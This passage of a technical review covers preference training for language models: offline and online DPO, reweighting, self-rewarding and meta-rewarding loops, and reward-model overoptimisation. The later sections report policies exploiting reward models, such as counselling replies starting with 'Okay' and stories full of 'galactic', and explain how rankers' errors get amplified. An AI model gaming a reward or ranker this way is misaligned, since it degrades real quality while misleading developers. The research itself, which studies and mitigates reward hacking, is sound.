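Fresh sampling is especially slow when a response involves dozens of web searches. In *OffSeeker*, Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter research agent with a single offline batch. They first fine-tuned a Qwen 3 model on 33,000 trajectories written by stronger models. A trajectory is a complete record of reasoning, searches and answers. The fine-tuned agent then wrote several trajectories per task, and a language model scored them. The researchers paired each of the two best with each of the two worst, making four pairs per task, and dropped pairs with equal or reversed scores. About 21,000 pairs remained.

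The table shows the percentage of tasks solved before and after DPO on those pairs, and the results of WebExplorer, an agent of similar size trained with online reinforcement learning.

| Benchmark | OffSeeker before DPO | OffSeeker after DPO | WebExplorer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GAIA | 47.6 | 51.5 | 47.6 |
| BrowseComp, Chinese | 24.2 | 26.6 | 31.8 |
| BrowseComp, English | 10.6 | 12.8 | 14.6 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 11.7 | 13.8 | 12.4 |
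| XBench-DeepSearch | 48.0 | 49.0 | 53.0 |
| WebWalkerQA | 60.0 | 61.7 | 58.0 |

DPO improved all six of OffSeeker's scores, but by only 1.0 to 3.9 points. Most of OffSeeker's ability came from imitating stronger models. Each agent leads on three benchmarks, but the two also learned from different demonstrations, so the comparison is weak evidence about how DPO itself compares with reinforcement learning.

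Agents tested before and after reinforcement learning give a better idea of how much it can add. Zhou, Zheng and colleagues list results for WebSailor-v2, a 30-billion-parameter agent whose score rose from 28.3% to 44.1% on the Chinese BrowseComp and from 24.4% to 35.3% on the English one. The scores of DeepDive, a 9-billion-parameter agent, barely changed on either. Online training can therefore improve an agent far more than DPO improved OffSeeker, but it doesn't do so reliably.

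The paper argues for offline training mainly on cost. A trial run of 50 GRPO steps cost about $350 in search fees, and each step took 20 to 30 minutes. The paper lists OffSeeker's search fees during training as zero, but this leaves out the searches needed to create the trajectories. Producing 21,000 pairs at four per task requires at least 5,250 tasks with four trajectories each. At the paper's rates of 15 searches per trajectory and a dollar per thousand searches, that comes to about $315. The real advantages of offline training are that a developer can collect the trajectories in advance, repeat failed searches without interrupting training, and reuse the data.

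### What repeated sampling costs

Zhang, Wang and colleagues measured compute directly for ordinary chat training. They ran three rounds of online DPO on several models, using a strong reward model to rank the responses. They also tested their own method, DOTA, which selects the prompts to sample responses for. It groups similar prompts, samples a few from each group, and then returns most often to the groups where the policy gives the rejected response a higher probability than the chosen one.

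The table shows the results for Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters. An EFLOP here is 10¹⁸ arithmetic operations. The first score averages nine tests with fixed answers, and the second is based on a judge model's assessments of answers to open-ended questions.

| Training data in each round | EFLOPs | Fixed answers | Open-ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| No preference training | – | 36.69 | – |
| Pairs for all prompts | 19.80 | 42.43 | 61.95 |
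| Pairs for a random 30% of prompts | 5.82 | 39.25 | 57.21 |
| Pairs for all prompts, best 30% kept | 10.80 | 42.74 | 61.77 |
| Pairs for 30% of prompts, chosen by DOTA | 5.97 | 42.79 | 61.88 |

DOTA matched training on all the data with less than a third of the compute. Its theoretical justification is weaker than its results. The paper treats the difference between two log-probabilities as a measure of the gradient's size, but the gradient depends on how that difference changes with the model's parameters. The measure also sums log-probabilities over whole responses, so it tends to favour pairs with a longer chosen response.

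The second and fourth rows show that dropping 70% of the pairs after sampling saved 9 EFLOPs, so training on all of them takes about 13 EFLOPs, and generating and scoring them takes about 7. Sampling therefore uses less computation than training, but it took more time in Tu and colleagues' maths experiment, where each round took 2 to 2.5 hours of sampling and one hour of training. A model generates text one token at a time, which leaves much of a processor's capacity idle, while training handles all the tokens of a response at once. Counts of operations therefore understate how much time frequent resampling takes.

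### Reweighting stored pairs

Zhou, Agrawal and colleagues try to get some of the benefit of fresh samples without generating any. Their method, WPO, multiplies the DPO loss for each stored pair by a weight for each of its two responses, so that pairs the policy might have written itself count for more. In principle the weight should be the response's probability, but whole-response probabilities differ so much that a single pair would dominate the training. WPO therefore uses the average per token:

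$$w(x,y) = \exp\!\left(\frac{1}{|y|}\sum_{t=1}^{|y|}\log\frac{\pi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}{\sum_{v}\pi(v \mid x, y_{<t})^2}\right)$$

The denominator is the average probability of a token sampled at that position. It stops the method from giving extra weight to prompts on which the policy is confident throughout. Without it, WPO lost more than half of its advantage over DPO.

The researchers trained a Mistral model and a Llama 3 model on UltraFeedback, and then on a hybrid dataset in which each prompt had five responses from the policy and one from GPT-4 Turbo. The table shows length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2, averaged over five runs, and accuracy on the school maths test GSM8K.

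| Training | Mistral, win rate | Mistral, maths | Llama 3, win rate | Llama 3, maths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9.5 | 38.9 | 26.0 | 75.8 |
| DPO, stored pairs | 20.6 | 30.2 | 28.2 | 74.7 |
| WPO, stored pairs | 24.4 | 32.6 | 33.8 | 72.0 |
| DPO, hybrid pairs | 37.9 | 32.2 | 44.2 | 75.1 |
| WPO, hybrid pairs | 42.0 | 30.7 | 45.8 | 66.7 |

Reweighting raised the win rate in every setting, but changing the data raised it far more. Part of that larger gain may reflect GPT-4 Turbo's preferences, since it wrote some of the hybrid responses, ranked all of them and also judges AlpacaEval 2. WPO did worse than DPO at maths in three of the four comparisons, with a drop of more than eight points for Llama 3 on the hybrid data.

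Weighting only by the rejected response's probability gave nearly the full benefit, while using only the chosen response's probability usually did worse than plain DPO. This also fits the squeezing effect. Zhou, Agrawal and colleagues acknowledge that WPO doesn't fully close the gap to on-policy training. Reweighting only changes how much each response in the dataset counts, so it can't correct a mistake that none of them contains.

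## Letting the model rank its own responses

The policy can also rank responses itself, by scoring several of its own and training on the result. This takes few resources, and the ranker can improve along with the policy. But *Self-Improvement of Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, points out that a self-generated response has no label, so nobody can train on it until something judges whether it is good. If the policy is the judge, no new judgement comes from outside, and any improvement has to come from what the policy already contains.

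That leaves two possible sources of improvement. The policy may be better at judging responses than at writing them, so training on its rankings improves its writing. Or training may make the policy's most likely responses even more likely, which helps if those are usually the better ones.

### Judging better than writing

*Mind the Gap* (2024) measures how much better a model judges than it writes. In its simplest form, the measure compares the responses a model approves of with all its responses. With u for the quality of a response:

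$$\text{gap} = \mathbb{E}\big[u(y) \mid \text{the model approves } y\big] - \mathbb{E}\big[u(y)\big]$$

Suppose a model solves 60% of a set of problems, and approves 90% of its correct answers and 60% of its wrong ones. Then 69% of the approved answers are correct, a gap of 9 points over the 60% for all its answers. If it approves right and wrong answers equally often, the gap is zero, however good the model is at solving the problems. If it approves wrong answers more often, the gap is negative and training on its judgments should make it worse.

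The table shows relative gaps, in percent, for Qwen 1.5 models on school maths problems. In one test the models gave only a verdict, and in the other they reasoned before giving a score.

| Parameters (billions) | 0.5 | 1.8 | 4 | 7 | 14 | 32 | 72 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verdict only | −1.6 | 2.4 | 4.6 | 7.5 | −6.1 | −2.3 | 4.6 |
| Reasoning, then a score | 0.0 | 1.0 | 2.1 | 1.8 | 1.7 | 1.8 | 2.5 |

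The gap doesn't grow steadily with model size, and for two of the larger models its sign depends on how they give their verdicts. So a developer who plans to use a model as its own ranker should first measure the gap with the prompt that training will use.

### Concentrating on what the model already favours

Huang, Block and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Improvement in Language Models*, start from the objection that processing a model's own output can't create information the model lacks. They answer that a model may contain knowledge that ordinary sampling rarely brings out. Computing the probability of a given response is easy, but finding the most probable response can be very hard.

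For example, suppose a model starts its response with token A 60% of the time and with token B 40% of the time. Three continuations are equally likely after A, and only one is possible after B. Choosing the most probable token at each step produces a response with a probability of 20%, while the response that starts with B has a probability of 40%.

Huang and colleagues use the term "sharpening" for training that shifts a model towards the responses it scores most highly itself. Their theory uses the simplest possible score, the response's log-probability under the starting model. With that as the reward, the usual goal of reward minus a penalty has the solution

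$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \;\propto\; \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)^{\,1 + 1/\beta}$$

If three responses have probabilities of 50%, 30% and 20%, sharpening with β = 1 changes them to 66%, 24% and 11%. With β = 0.1, the first response gets 99.6%. This resembles lowering the sampling temperature, except that it applies to whole responses instead of single tokens.

Sharpening helps only if the favoured response is good. If the 50% response is the only correct one, accuracy rises from 50% to nearly 100%, but if only the 30% response is correct, accuracy falls from 30% to almost zero.

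To see which case is more common, Huang and colleagues sampled 50 responses per prompt from seven models on six tasks and kept the most probable one. This often beat choosing the most probable token at each step. For Phi-3.5-mini, a small model, correct solutions to competition maths problems were noticeably more probable than incorrect ones. Fine-tuning on the selected responses also improved the models they tried it on, so training can preserve at least some of the benefit.

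The model must also write its favoured response often enough for sampling to find it. With y* for the most probable response to a prompt, Huang and colleagues measure this by

$$C = \mathbb{E}_{x}\left[\frac{1}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y^* \mid x)}\right]$$

If y* has a probability of 1% for every prompt, C is 100, and it takes 100 samples on average to see y* once. They prove that, in the worst case, the number of samples needed grows in proportion to C. Reinforcement learning that deliberately explores unusual responses can avoid this growth, but only under further assumptions about the model.

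### What the theory of repeated self-rewarding proves

Fu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Why Self-Rewarding Works*, extend this analysis to several rounds. In each round, the reward is the log-probability under the latest policy, which also serves as the reference model. If every round reached its exact optimum, the policy after T rounds would be

$$\pi_T(y \mid x) \;\propto\; \pi_0(y \mid x)^{(1+1/\beta)^T}$$

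With β = 1, three rounds raise the starting probabilities to the eighth power, and the 50% response in the earlier example reaches 98%.

Fu and colleagues first prove a limit on what a single round can do. They count a round as failed on a prompt if the new policy gives its own most probable response a probability of at most one half. For the hardest problems, with n training samples and a set Π of possible models, the failure rate is at least of the order of

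$$\sqrt{\frac{C \log |\Pi|}{n}}$$

They then prove that repeated rounds overcome this limit. The influence of the starting model shrinks exponentially with the number of rounds, and the remaining error falls in proportion to 1/√n.

These theorems prove less than the paper's title suggests. The "optimal" response in them is the one to which the policy assigns the highest probability. The reward involves no human preferences, correct answers or judging prompt. Overcoming a poor start therefore means that a policy that first spreads its probability across responses comes to concentrate it on one. If the policy starts out favouring a wrong answer, it assigns that answer even more probability.

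The theorems also assume that, in every round, the top response has at least some minimum probability and leads the next one by a fixed margin. For long responses, that minimum is tiny. If every token in a 200-token response has a probability of 90%, the whole response has a probability of about one in 1.4 billion. C is then about 1.4 billion, while practical experiments train on a few thousand pairs. The theory fits better when answers are short, or when many responses lead to the same final answer and one can add their probabilities.

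### Scoring responses through a judging prompt

The best-known method asks the policy for a verdict in words. Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Rewarding Language Models*, a different team from the one behind RRHF, applied it to Llama 2 with 70 billion parameters. Each round has five steps:

1. A fixed chat model writes new prompts, using a few existing ones as examples.
2. The policy samples four responses to each prompt at temperature 0.7.
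3. The policy scores each response three times, and the scores are averaged. The judging prompt awards one point each for relevance, coverage, usefulness, clarity and expert quality.
4. The highest-scoring response becomes the chosen one and the lowest-scoring the rejected one. Ties are dropped.
5. DPO trains the policy on these pairs.

The training did use some outside judgement before the first round. Yuan and colleagues fine-tuned the model on 3,200 human-written answers and 1,630 examples of judging. A fine-tuned model wrote the judgements, but the researchers kept only those whose scores agreed with human rankings.

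The win rates in the table come from AlpacaEval 2 without length control. The last column shows how often the model ranked two human-written responses in the same order as people did. Yuan and colleagues count the fine-tuned model as the first of three iterations, so there were only two rounds of DPO.

| Model | New pairs | Win rate | Average length (characters) | Agreement with people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
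| After fine-tuning | – | 9.94% | 1,092 | 78.7% |
| After one round of DPO | 3,964 | 15.38% | 1,552 | 80.4% |
| After two rounds of DPO | 6,942 | 20.44% | 2,552 | 81.7% |

The win rate doubled, but so did the length of the answers, and AlpacaEval's judge is known to score longer answers higher. Human raters also preferred the later models, but the raters were the researchers themselves and compared answers to only 50 prompts.

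The evidence that self-training improved the judge is even weaker. The judge's agreement with people rose from 65.1% to 78.7% when the researchers added the judging examples, but by only three more points over the two rounds of self-training. Most of its measured ability therefore came from human rankings. The test covered about 190 prompts, so chance could explain much of the increase from self-training.

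The wording of the judging prompt mattered more than self-training did. The same model's rankings agreed with people's 26.6% of the time with an earlier five-point prompt and 65.1% of the time with the new one. Random guesses would reach 50%, so the older prompt probably led to many tied scores, which count as errors.

Self-rewarding helped little with mathematics. Accuracy on school maths problems fell from 60.3% to 57.7% over the two rounds, and MT-Bench scores for maths, code and reasoning rose less than scores for other subjects. Yuan and colleagues conclude that their training mainly helps a model make better use of knowledge it already has. *Process-based Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2025) addresses the weakness in mathematics by having the model judge each step of a solution instead of the whole answer.

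### Training the judge as well

Self-rewarding trains the model to write better responses, and any improvement in its judging is a side effect. *Meta-Rewarding Language Models* (2024) adds training pairs for the judge. The model writes seven responses per prompt and judges each one eleven times. For the response whose scores vary most, the model compares its judgements in pairs and picks the one in each pair that better follows the scoring rules. The best and worst judgements become a DPO pair, as do the best and worst responses.

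The method also limits length. Among responses that score within a set tolerance of the best one, the shortest becomes the chosen response. Among those close to the lowest score, the longest becomes the rejected one. If scores run from 2 to 5 and the tolerance is 20% of that range, the chosen response is the shortest one scoring at least 4.4.

The experiment used Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters. Its length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 rose from 22.9% to 25.5% after fine-tuning on judging examples. The table shows the later results for both methods, which used the same length limit.

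| Method | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-rewarding | 26.9% | 30.4% | 34.9% | 35.5% |
| Meta-rewarding | 27.9% | 32.7% | 35.5% | 39.4% |

Plain self-rewarding gained ten points while the average answer stayed at about 2,000 characters. This is better evidence for self-rewarding than the original experiment, because longer answers can't explain the gain.

The case for training the judge is less clear. Meta-rewarding led by only 0.6 points after three rounds and by 4 points after four, although only the first two rounds trained the judge. Each win rate has a standard error of up to 1.7 points. The same model also judges the judgements, and it has some of the same faults. It preferred longer judgements, so the researchers had to filter those out.

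### Ranking by the change in log-probability

A model trained with DPO can rank responses without a judging prompt. Its implicit reward, β log(π/π_ref), measures how much more probable DPO has made a response. *Bootstrapping Language Models with DPO Implicit Rewards* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2024) uses this reward to rank new responses in a method called DICE. In each round, the latest policy writes 16 responses per prompt, and the ones with the highest and lowest implicit rewards form a pair. DPO then trains the policy on these pairs, with the latest policy as the new reference model.

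A short calculation shows what this reward asks for. If a round found the exact optimum for the implicit reward, with the same β as before, the new policy would be

$$\pi_{t+1} \;\propto\; \pi_t \cdot \frac{\pi_t}{\pi_{t-1}}$$

The policy would repeat its previous step. If DPO on the original preference data tripled the ratio of response A's probability to response B's, the next round would triple it again. DICE moves the policy further in the direction set by the original preference data. This can help if the first round of DPO stopped too early, but it also amplifies any bias the first round introduced.

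Length is one such bias. In the first round, the chosen responses were on average 1,031 characters longer than the rejected ones. Chen and colleagues therefore subtract a penalty for length before ranking:

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi_t(y \mid x)}{\pi_{t-1}(y \mid x)} - \alpha\,|y|$$

They set α so that the chosen and rejected responses have nearly the same average length. A value of 0.023 reduced the difference to −21 characters.

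DICE also mixes in pairs from the first round of DPO, which keeps some outside judgement in the training data. Chen and colleagues call these older pairs human preference data, but they come from UltraFeedback, which a language model labelled. An even mix of old and new pairs worked best in their tests with Zephyr.

The table compares DICE with two alternatives, again by length-controlled win rate. One continues DPO on the stored pairs, and the other ranks new responses with a judging prompt.

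| Training | Zephyr, round 1 | Zephyr, round 2 | Llama 3, round 1 | Llama 3, round 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stored pairs | 13.4% | 5.0% | 20.2% | 21.0% |
| Judging prompt | 15.4% | 14.1% | 20.3% | 21.8% |
| DICE | 19.0% | 20.7% | 25.1% | 27.6% |

Zephyr started at 12.69% and Llama 3 at 18.20%, so DICE improved them by 8.02 and 9.35 points. Chen and colleagues chose β for each method using results on the same benchmark, which somewhat inflates all the figures but should affect the comparison between methods less.

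The length penalty accounts for much of the gain. Without old pairs, Zephyr's win rate after one round was 18.9% with the penalty and only 13.3% without it. Doubling the penalty shortened the answers to 876 characters and lowered the win rate to 14.4%. With the original penalty, adding old pairs raised the first-round win rate by only 0.15 points.

The implicit reward also ranked the policy's own text fairly well. On 500 pairs of Zephyr's responses, it agreed with GPT-4o 69.8% of the time. A separate reward model trained on the same preference data agreed 62.4% of the time, and one trained on about nine times as much data agreed 65.6% of the time.

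*SeRA* (2024) uses implicit rewards too, and selects training pairs by the margin between the two responses' rewards.

### Why the gains fade

Chen and colleagues saw no further improvement after three rounds. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) offer an explanation in *Temporal Self-Rewarding Language Models*. As the policy improves, its worst responses improve too, so the chosen and rejected responses become more alike. In their experiment with the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, the difference in quality, as rated by GPT-4o-mini, shrank to about a ninth of its initial size over four rounds.

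They argue that this makes the DPO gradient vanish. With h for the model's internal representation of a response and K for a constant that depends on the pair, they derive this bound on the difference between the gradient's two pushes:

$$\big\lVert \nabla \log \pi(y_c \mid x) - \nabla \log \pi(y_r \mid x) \big\rVert \;\le\; K\,\lVert h_c - h_r \rVert$$

If the two representations converge, the right-hand side goes to zero and training stops.

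The measured loss of contrast is convincing, but the conclusion about the gradient is not, because the proof treats responses as points that can move arbitrarily close together, and two different texts always differ by at least one token. Razin and colleagues' refusal experiment is a practical counterexample, in which DPO on mostly similar pairs changed the model a great deal.

More likely, the labels carry less information. When the ranker can hardly distinguish two responses, its ranking is nearly random. Each pair still changes the policy, but the changes largely cancel over many pairs. Training didn't stop in Wang and colleagues' experiment either, since plain self-rewarding still gained 2.6 points in its last round.

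In each round, the policy and the original fine-tuned model each write seven responses to each prompt, and the policy scores them all. The policy's highest-scoring response becomes the chosen response, and the lowest-scoring response overall, often from the original model, becomes the rejected one. DPO on these pairs produces a temporary "future" model, which writes seven more responses. If the best of these scores higher than the chosen response, it replaces it. The policy then trains on the updated pairs, starting from the weights it had before the temporary model was made.

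The table shows plain win rates on AlpacaEval 2 for Llama 3.1. The full method trains two models per round, so two rounds of it take as many training runs as four rounds of the other methods.

| Method | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-rewarding | 11.0% | 15.7% | 17.1% | 19.7% |
| Older rejected responses only | 11.6% | 19.7% | 27.2% | 29.1% |
| Older rejected and newer chosen responses | 19.1% | 29.4% | – | – |

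The older rejected responses account for almost all of the improvement. With length control, they raise the final figure from 19.9% to 25.7%, and adding the newer chosen responses raises it to 27.9%. The full method also beat self-rewarding by 12.5 points for a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, but by only 3.1 points for the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1. It hardly beat self-rewarding for a 3-billion-parameter Llama, which scored below 4% with either method.

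Wang and colleagues also used Auto-J, a separate judge model with 13 billion parameters, as the judge instead of the policy itself. The final win rate rose from 19.7% to 28.9% for plain self-rewarding and from 29.4% to 35.4% for their own method. They conclude that a stronger outside judge beats self-judging. With length control, however, both methods scored lower with Auto-J. Plain self-rewarding fell from 19.9% to 19.6%, and their own method fell from 27.9% to 19.9%. The outside judge seems mainly to have led to longer answers.

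### When the model judges badly

So far, the policy's verdicts were good enough for training to help. Zhu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Mitigating the Fragility of Self-Rewarding Optimization*, tested how good they need to be. They trained the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 to answer safety-related prompts well, using GPT-5 as the standard for both answers and verdicts. They flipped some of the model's verdicts to set its initial agreement with GPT-5 at different levels. At the start, 89.9% of its answers were good.

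| Initial agreement with GPT-5 | Change in good answers after three rounds |
|---|---|
| 84.8% (no verdicts flipped) | +2.3 points |
| 80.6% | +0.3 points |
| About 76% | −6.1 points |
| 72.1% | −13.3 points |
| 17.0% | −78.3 points |

Correcting wrong verdicts instead raised the share of good answers to 95.6%. Self-rewarding thus helped only when the judge's accuracy was above around 80%. That threshold won't carry over to other tasks, and Zhu and colleagues say it depends on both the model and the task. One reason is that raw agreement depends on how many answers are good. A judge that approved every answer would agree with GPT-5 89.9% of the time here, more than the real judge did, but would be useless for ranking.

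Bad verdicts do more damage when the judge changes along with the policy. In a control run, Zhu and colleagues kept the starting model as the judge throughout. At 72.1% agreement, after the first round, the share of good answers fell another 12.8 points when the policy judged itself, but only 0.1 points with the fixed judge. At 17.0% agreement, it fell another 48.8 points when the policy judged itself and 6.0 points with the fixed judge.

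Their explanation is that the same parameters produce both the answers and the judgments. An update based on wrong judgments can make the next judgments worse, which corrupts the next update. They prove that a single update can have this effect, but not that the effect must continue over many rounds.

Collapse can happen without any deliberate errors. In three rounds on ordinary prompts, the share of good answers from a Llama model with 3 billion parameters fell from 88.6% to 45.4%, while three larger models improved. To prevent this, Zhu and colleagues measure which parameter changes would alter the model's judgments of 16 fixed responses, and halve the part of each update in those directions. With this method, the small model fell to 84.4% instead, and the larger models kept nearly all their gains.

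Wang, He and colleagues (2024), in *CREAM*, instead try to detect unreliable verdicts. Their method ranks each set of responses twice, by the implicit rewards of the current policy and of the previous round's policy. The more the two rankings agree, the more strongly the policy trains on the result. With c for the degree of agreement, between one half and one, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = c\,\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}}(y_c \succ y_r) + (1-c)\,\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}}(y_r \succ y_c)$$

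This loss is lowest when the gap between the two implicit rewards equals log(c/(1 − c)), which is 2.2 for c = 0.9 and 0.4 for c = 0.6. When c = 0.5, the loss trains the policy to give both responses the same implicit reward.

They report better results than with plain self-rewarding, particularly for models of about 7 billion parameters. Still, agreement between two rounds shows only that a ranking is stable. The current policy was trained from the previous one and shares most of its mistakes, so both may confidently rank the same wrong answer higher.

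### Favouring its own text

Zhu and colleagues list self-preference, a judge's tendency to favour text it wrote, among the biases that earlier studies found in language models used as judges. This bias may matter less when the judge wrote all the responses it ranks, because if it adds the same bonus to each one, their order stays the same. The bias matters when the list also includes responses from other models. In the temporal method, for example, the current policy compares its own responses with those of an older model, so a bonus for its own style could make the older responses look worse than they are.

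A preference for text that the model finds probable doesn't cancel, because some of its own responses are more typical of it than others. Suppose the judge's score is the true quality q(y) plus a small multiple k of the response's log-probability. The best policy for that score is

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \;\propto\; \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)^{\,1+k/\beta}\,\exp\!\left(\frac{q(y)}{\beta}\right)$$

With k = 0.05 and β = 0.1, the exponent on the old probabilities is 1.5. The policy then learns from response quality while also concentrating probability on responses it already found likely. If the bias persists and the reference model is reset after each round, the exponent reaches about 3.4 after three rounds.

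The frozen-judge experiment shows that a self-judging loop can amplify errors, but those errors came from flipped verdicts. To find out whether self-preference also grows, researchers would have to measure it after each round by comparing the model's responses with responses from other models that people rated equally good.

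## What goes wrong with self-generated rankings, and what limits it

A policy that trains on rankings of its own responses can overoptimise, meaning that the ranker's score keeps rising after the responses have stopped improving, or even while they get worse. One version of RRHF overoptimised until it produced strings of irrelevant thanks. Song and colleagues feared the same problem, so they did not let PRO's own responses rank first. Other failures build up more slowly. Labelling errors carry over from one round to the next, and the policy can lose variety or abilities that nobody is measuring.

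### How sampling finds the ranker's mistakes

A ranker's score is the quality of a response plus some error. Choosing the highest-scoring of several responses therefore selects for both high quality and upward error, and the score alone doesn't show which of them made a response win.

Suppose one in a thousand of the policy's responses contains a flattering phrase, and the ranker overrates the phrase so much that any response containing it wins. If the policy writes eight responses per prompt, 0.8% of the lists contain the phrase, so 0.8% of the chosen responses do too, eight times its natural rate. Training on those responses makes the policy write the phrase more often, so more of the next round's lists contain it. The same mistake has no direct effect in a fixed dataset of other models' responses unless the phrase occurs there.

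A KL penalty limits this, but it limits real improvements as much as scoring errors. If the phrase is worth one extra point, the policy that best balances reward and penalty at β = 0.1 uses it in 96% of responses. At β = 1 the policy uses it in only 0.3%, but a response that really was a point better would gain just as little probability.

Measuring overoptimisation requires a standard that the policy isn't trained on. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, used a fixed "gold" reward model in place of human judges. It labelled the data for a second reward model, the proxy, and they then optimised policies against the proxy while tracking the gold score. For reinforcement learning, the gold score follows the curve

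$$R(d) = d\,(a - b\log d), \qquad d = \sqrt{\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}})}$$

where a and b depend on the size of the proxy and the amount of data behind it. The score peaks at d = e^(a/b − 1). At 2.7 times that distance, or 7.4 times the KL divergence, all the improvement is gone.

### Overoptimisation without a reward model

DPO shows the same pattern, although it trains no separate reward model. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) trained Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarise forum posts. They used stored comparisons and three losses (DPO, IPO and SLiC), each with seven values of β, and used GPT-4 to compare the models' summaries with those in the dataset.

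As the policies moved away from the reference model, their win rates rose and then fell. With a weak penalty, most runs peaked within the first quarter of one pass through the data. The smallest model overoptimised almost immediately, while the largest model hardly did when trained with IPO. Gao and colleagues' curve fits these win rates too, although a plain quadratic in d fits about as well.

Rafailov and colleagues' explanation is that the data leaves most responses unconstrained. Suppose three responses, A, B and C, are equally likely under the reference model, and the dataset contains two pairs, where A is preferred to B in one and B to A in the other. The DPO loss is then lowest for any policy that makes A and B equally likely, whether it writes each of them half the time or almost always writes C, which nobody has ranked.

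This cause matters less when responses are freshly sampled from the policy. If C becomes more probable, it appears among the next round's responses, where the ranker can place it last. This only helps if the ranker recognises C as bad, so sampling from the policy replaces one source of error with another, the ranker's mistakes. The experiments used only stored data, so they don't show which source does more damage.

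Length accounts for part of the problem. Rafailov and colleagues regressed each response's log-ratio to the reference model on its length. Length predicted this ratio best for the smallest model and for runs with a tight KL budget, which suggests that a policy with little capacity to change learns the simplest feature first. A length penalty improved the length-corrected win rates, but the policies still overoptimised.

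### When the ranker learns from the policy's responses

If the policy drifts towards responses that the ranker misjudges, the obvious remedy is to retrain the ranker on those responses. But then the policy influences what the ranker learns next. Gauthier, Bach and Jordan (2026), in *Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF*, analyse this loop (RLHF is reinforcement learning from human feedback). They show that a policy that took its effect on the next reward model into account would maximise

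$$\tilde r(x,y) = r(x,y) + \langle \bar g,\, I(x,y)\rangle$$

Here I(x, y) is the change in the reward model's parameters when the response gets slightly more weight in the training data, and ḡ is the direction in which parameter changes raise the scores of the policy's responses on average. The second term therefore estimates how learning from this response would change those scores. It tends to be negative for an overrated response, because a correct label lowers the score.

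Standard training leaves this term out, so the policy keeps learning to produce whatever the current reward model overrates. "Alignment collapse" is when retraining on the resulting data entrenches these errors. In small simulations, this happened mostly when the reward model had too little capacity to represent true quality. Larger reward models made standard training much better, so retraining can work if the reward model is able to learn the correction.

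Computing the missing term exactly is impractical for a large model. The proposed method, foresighted policy optimization, instead uses the latest change in the reward model's score. In its simplest form, if one version of the reward model gave a response 3.0 and the next gives it 2.4, the method subtracts a further multiple of the 0.6 drop. The version for paired comparisons also needs gradients from the reward model for every candidate.

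The language-model test used Llama 3.2 with 1 billion parameters. In each of 500 iterations, the policy wrote eight responses and learned to imitate the best one, and the reward model then learned from new comparisons. Another model judged the final policies' answers to 817 TruthfulQA questions. Foresighted optimization beat standard training in 63.2% of the comparisons that weren't ties when it had access to the judge that supplied the preference labels, but this comparison is uneven because standard training chose responses without that access. When foresighted optimization also lacked access, it won 242 comparisons, lost 201 and tied 374, a win rate of 54.6% excluding ties.

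That advantage is small, and a gap this large in either direction would arise by chance about 6% of the time. The experiment trained only the final layer of the reward model, which reduced the compute needed for gradients. It used best-of-n fine-tuning, which doesn't directly train the policy to make rejected responses less likely. The feedback between policy and ranker doesn't depend on whether training does this, but the size of the benefit might.

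### Penalising exploits as they appear

Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, leave the reward model as it is and correct its scores during training. Their method, Dynalize, has a large language model read 32 recent responses every five steps, look for bad habits that the reward model seems to favour, and write a penalty for at most one new habit. A smaller model checks every response against the current penalties. The reward becomes

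$$r_t(x,y) = r_{\mathrm{RM}}(x,y) - 0.5\sum_{j} h_j(x,y)$$

where h_j is 1 if the response shows habit j and 0 otherwise. When none of the sampled responses shows a habit any more, its penalty is dropped from the list.

Two runs each trained a Qwen 3.5 model with 35 billion parameters for 200 steps of GRPO, one to reply to patients as a counsellor and the other to write short stories. The table shows scores on benchmarks not used in training.

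| Training | Counselling, best | Counselling, final | Stories, best | Stories, final |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model alone | 3.69 | 3.37 | 58.9 | 54.8 |
| With Dynalize | 3.92 | 3.80 | 62.1 | 60.5 |

When training used the reward model alone, the reward score kept rising while the benchmark scores fell. About 60% of the counsellor's replies eventually began with "Okay", and almost every story contained the word "galactic", whatever the prompt. Some habits spread to the model's reasoning, which the reward model never scored.

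GLM 5.2 both wrote the penalties and judged the counselling benchmark, so Dynalize may have trained the policy to match that model's preferences. But scoring with a different judge produced a similar gap, with final scores of 3.54 and 4.06.

Baldo and colleagues also tested whether a better reward model would be enough. They expanded the original dataset of about 30,000 pairs with 15,000 more that contrasted good responses with ones showing the discovered habits. The policy exploited the new reward model as well, mostly in different ways. The new model's accuracy on held-out comparisons was 78.6%, against 78.5% for the old one, so held-out accuracy is a poor guide to how easily a policy can exploit a ranker.

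The main drawback is the extra judging, about 102,000 responses in a run of this length. The method also can't detect a habit until the policy shows it. All of this evidence comes from reinforcement learning. Since the penalties only change the scores, a developer could apply them before sorting responses for a ranking loss, but these experiments don't measure how well that would work.

### Labelling errors over several rounds

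Even if a policy never exploits the ranker, wrong labels can accumulate. When each round's policy becomes the next reference model, every round's changes remain in the final policy. Errors that are independent from round to round partly cancel, so over nine rounds they grow to about three times one round's error, while the true signal grows ninefold. A mistake the ranker makes in every round also grows ninefold.

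DPO adds another difficulty because it gives the most weight to pairs that the policy orders differently from their labels. Once the policy has learned the true preference, these are mostly mislabelled pairs. If the policy is 90% confident in the correct order, a correctly labelled pair has a weight of 0.1 and a mislabelled one 0.9.

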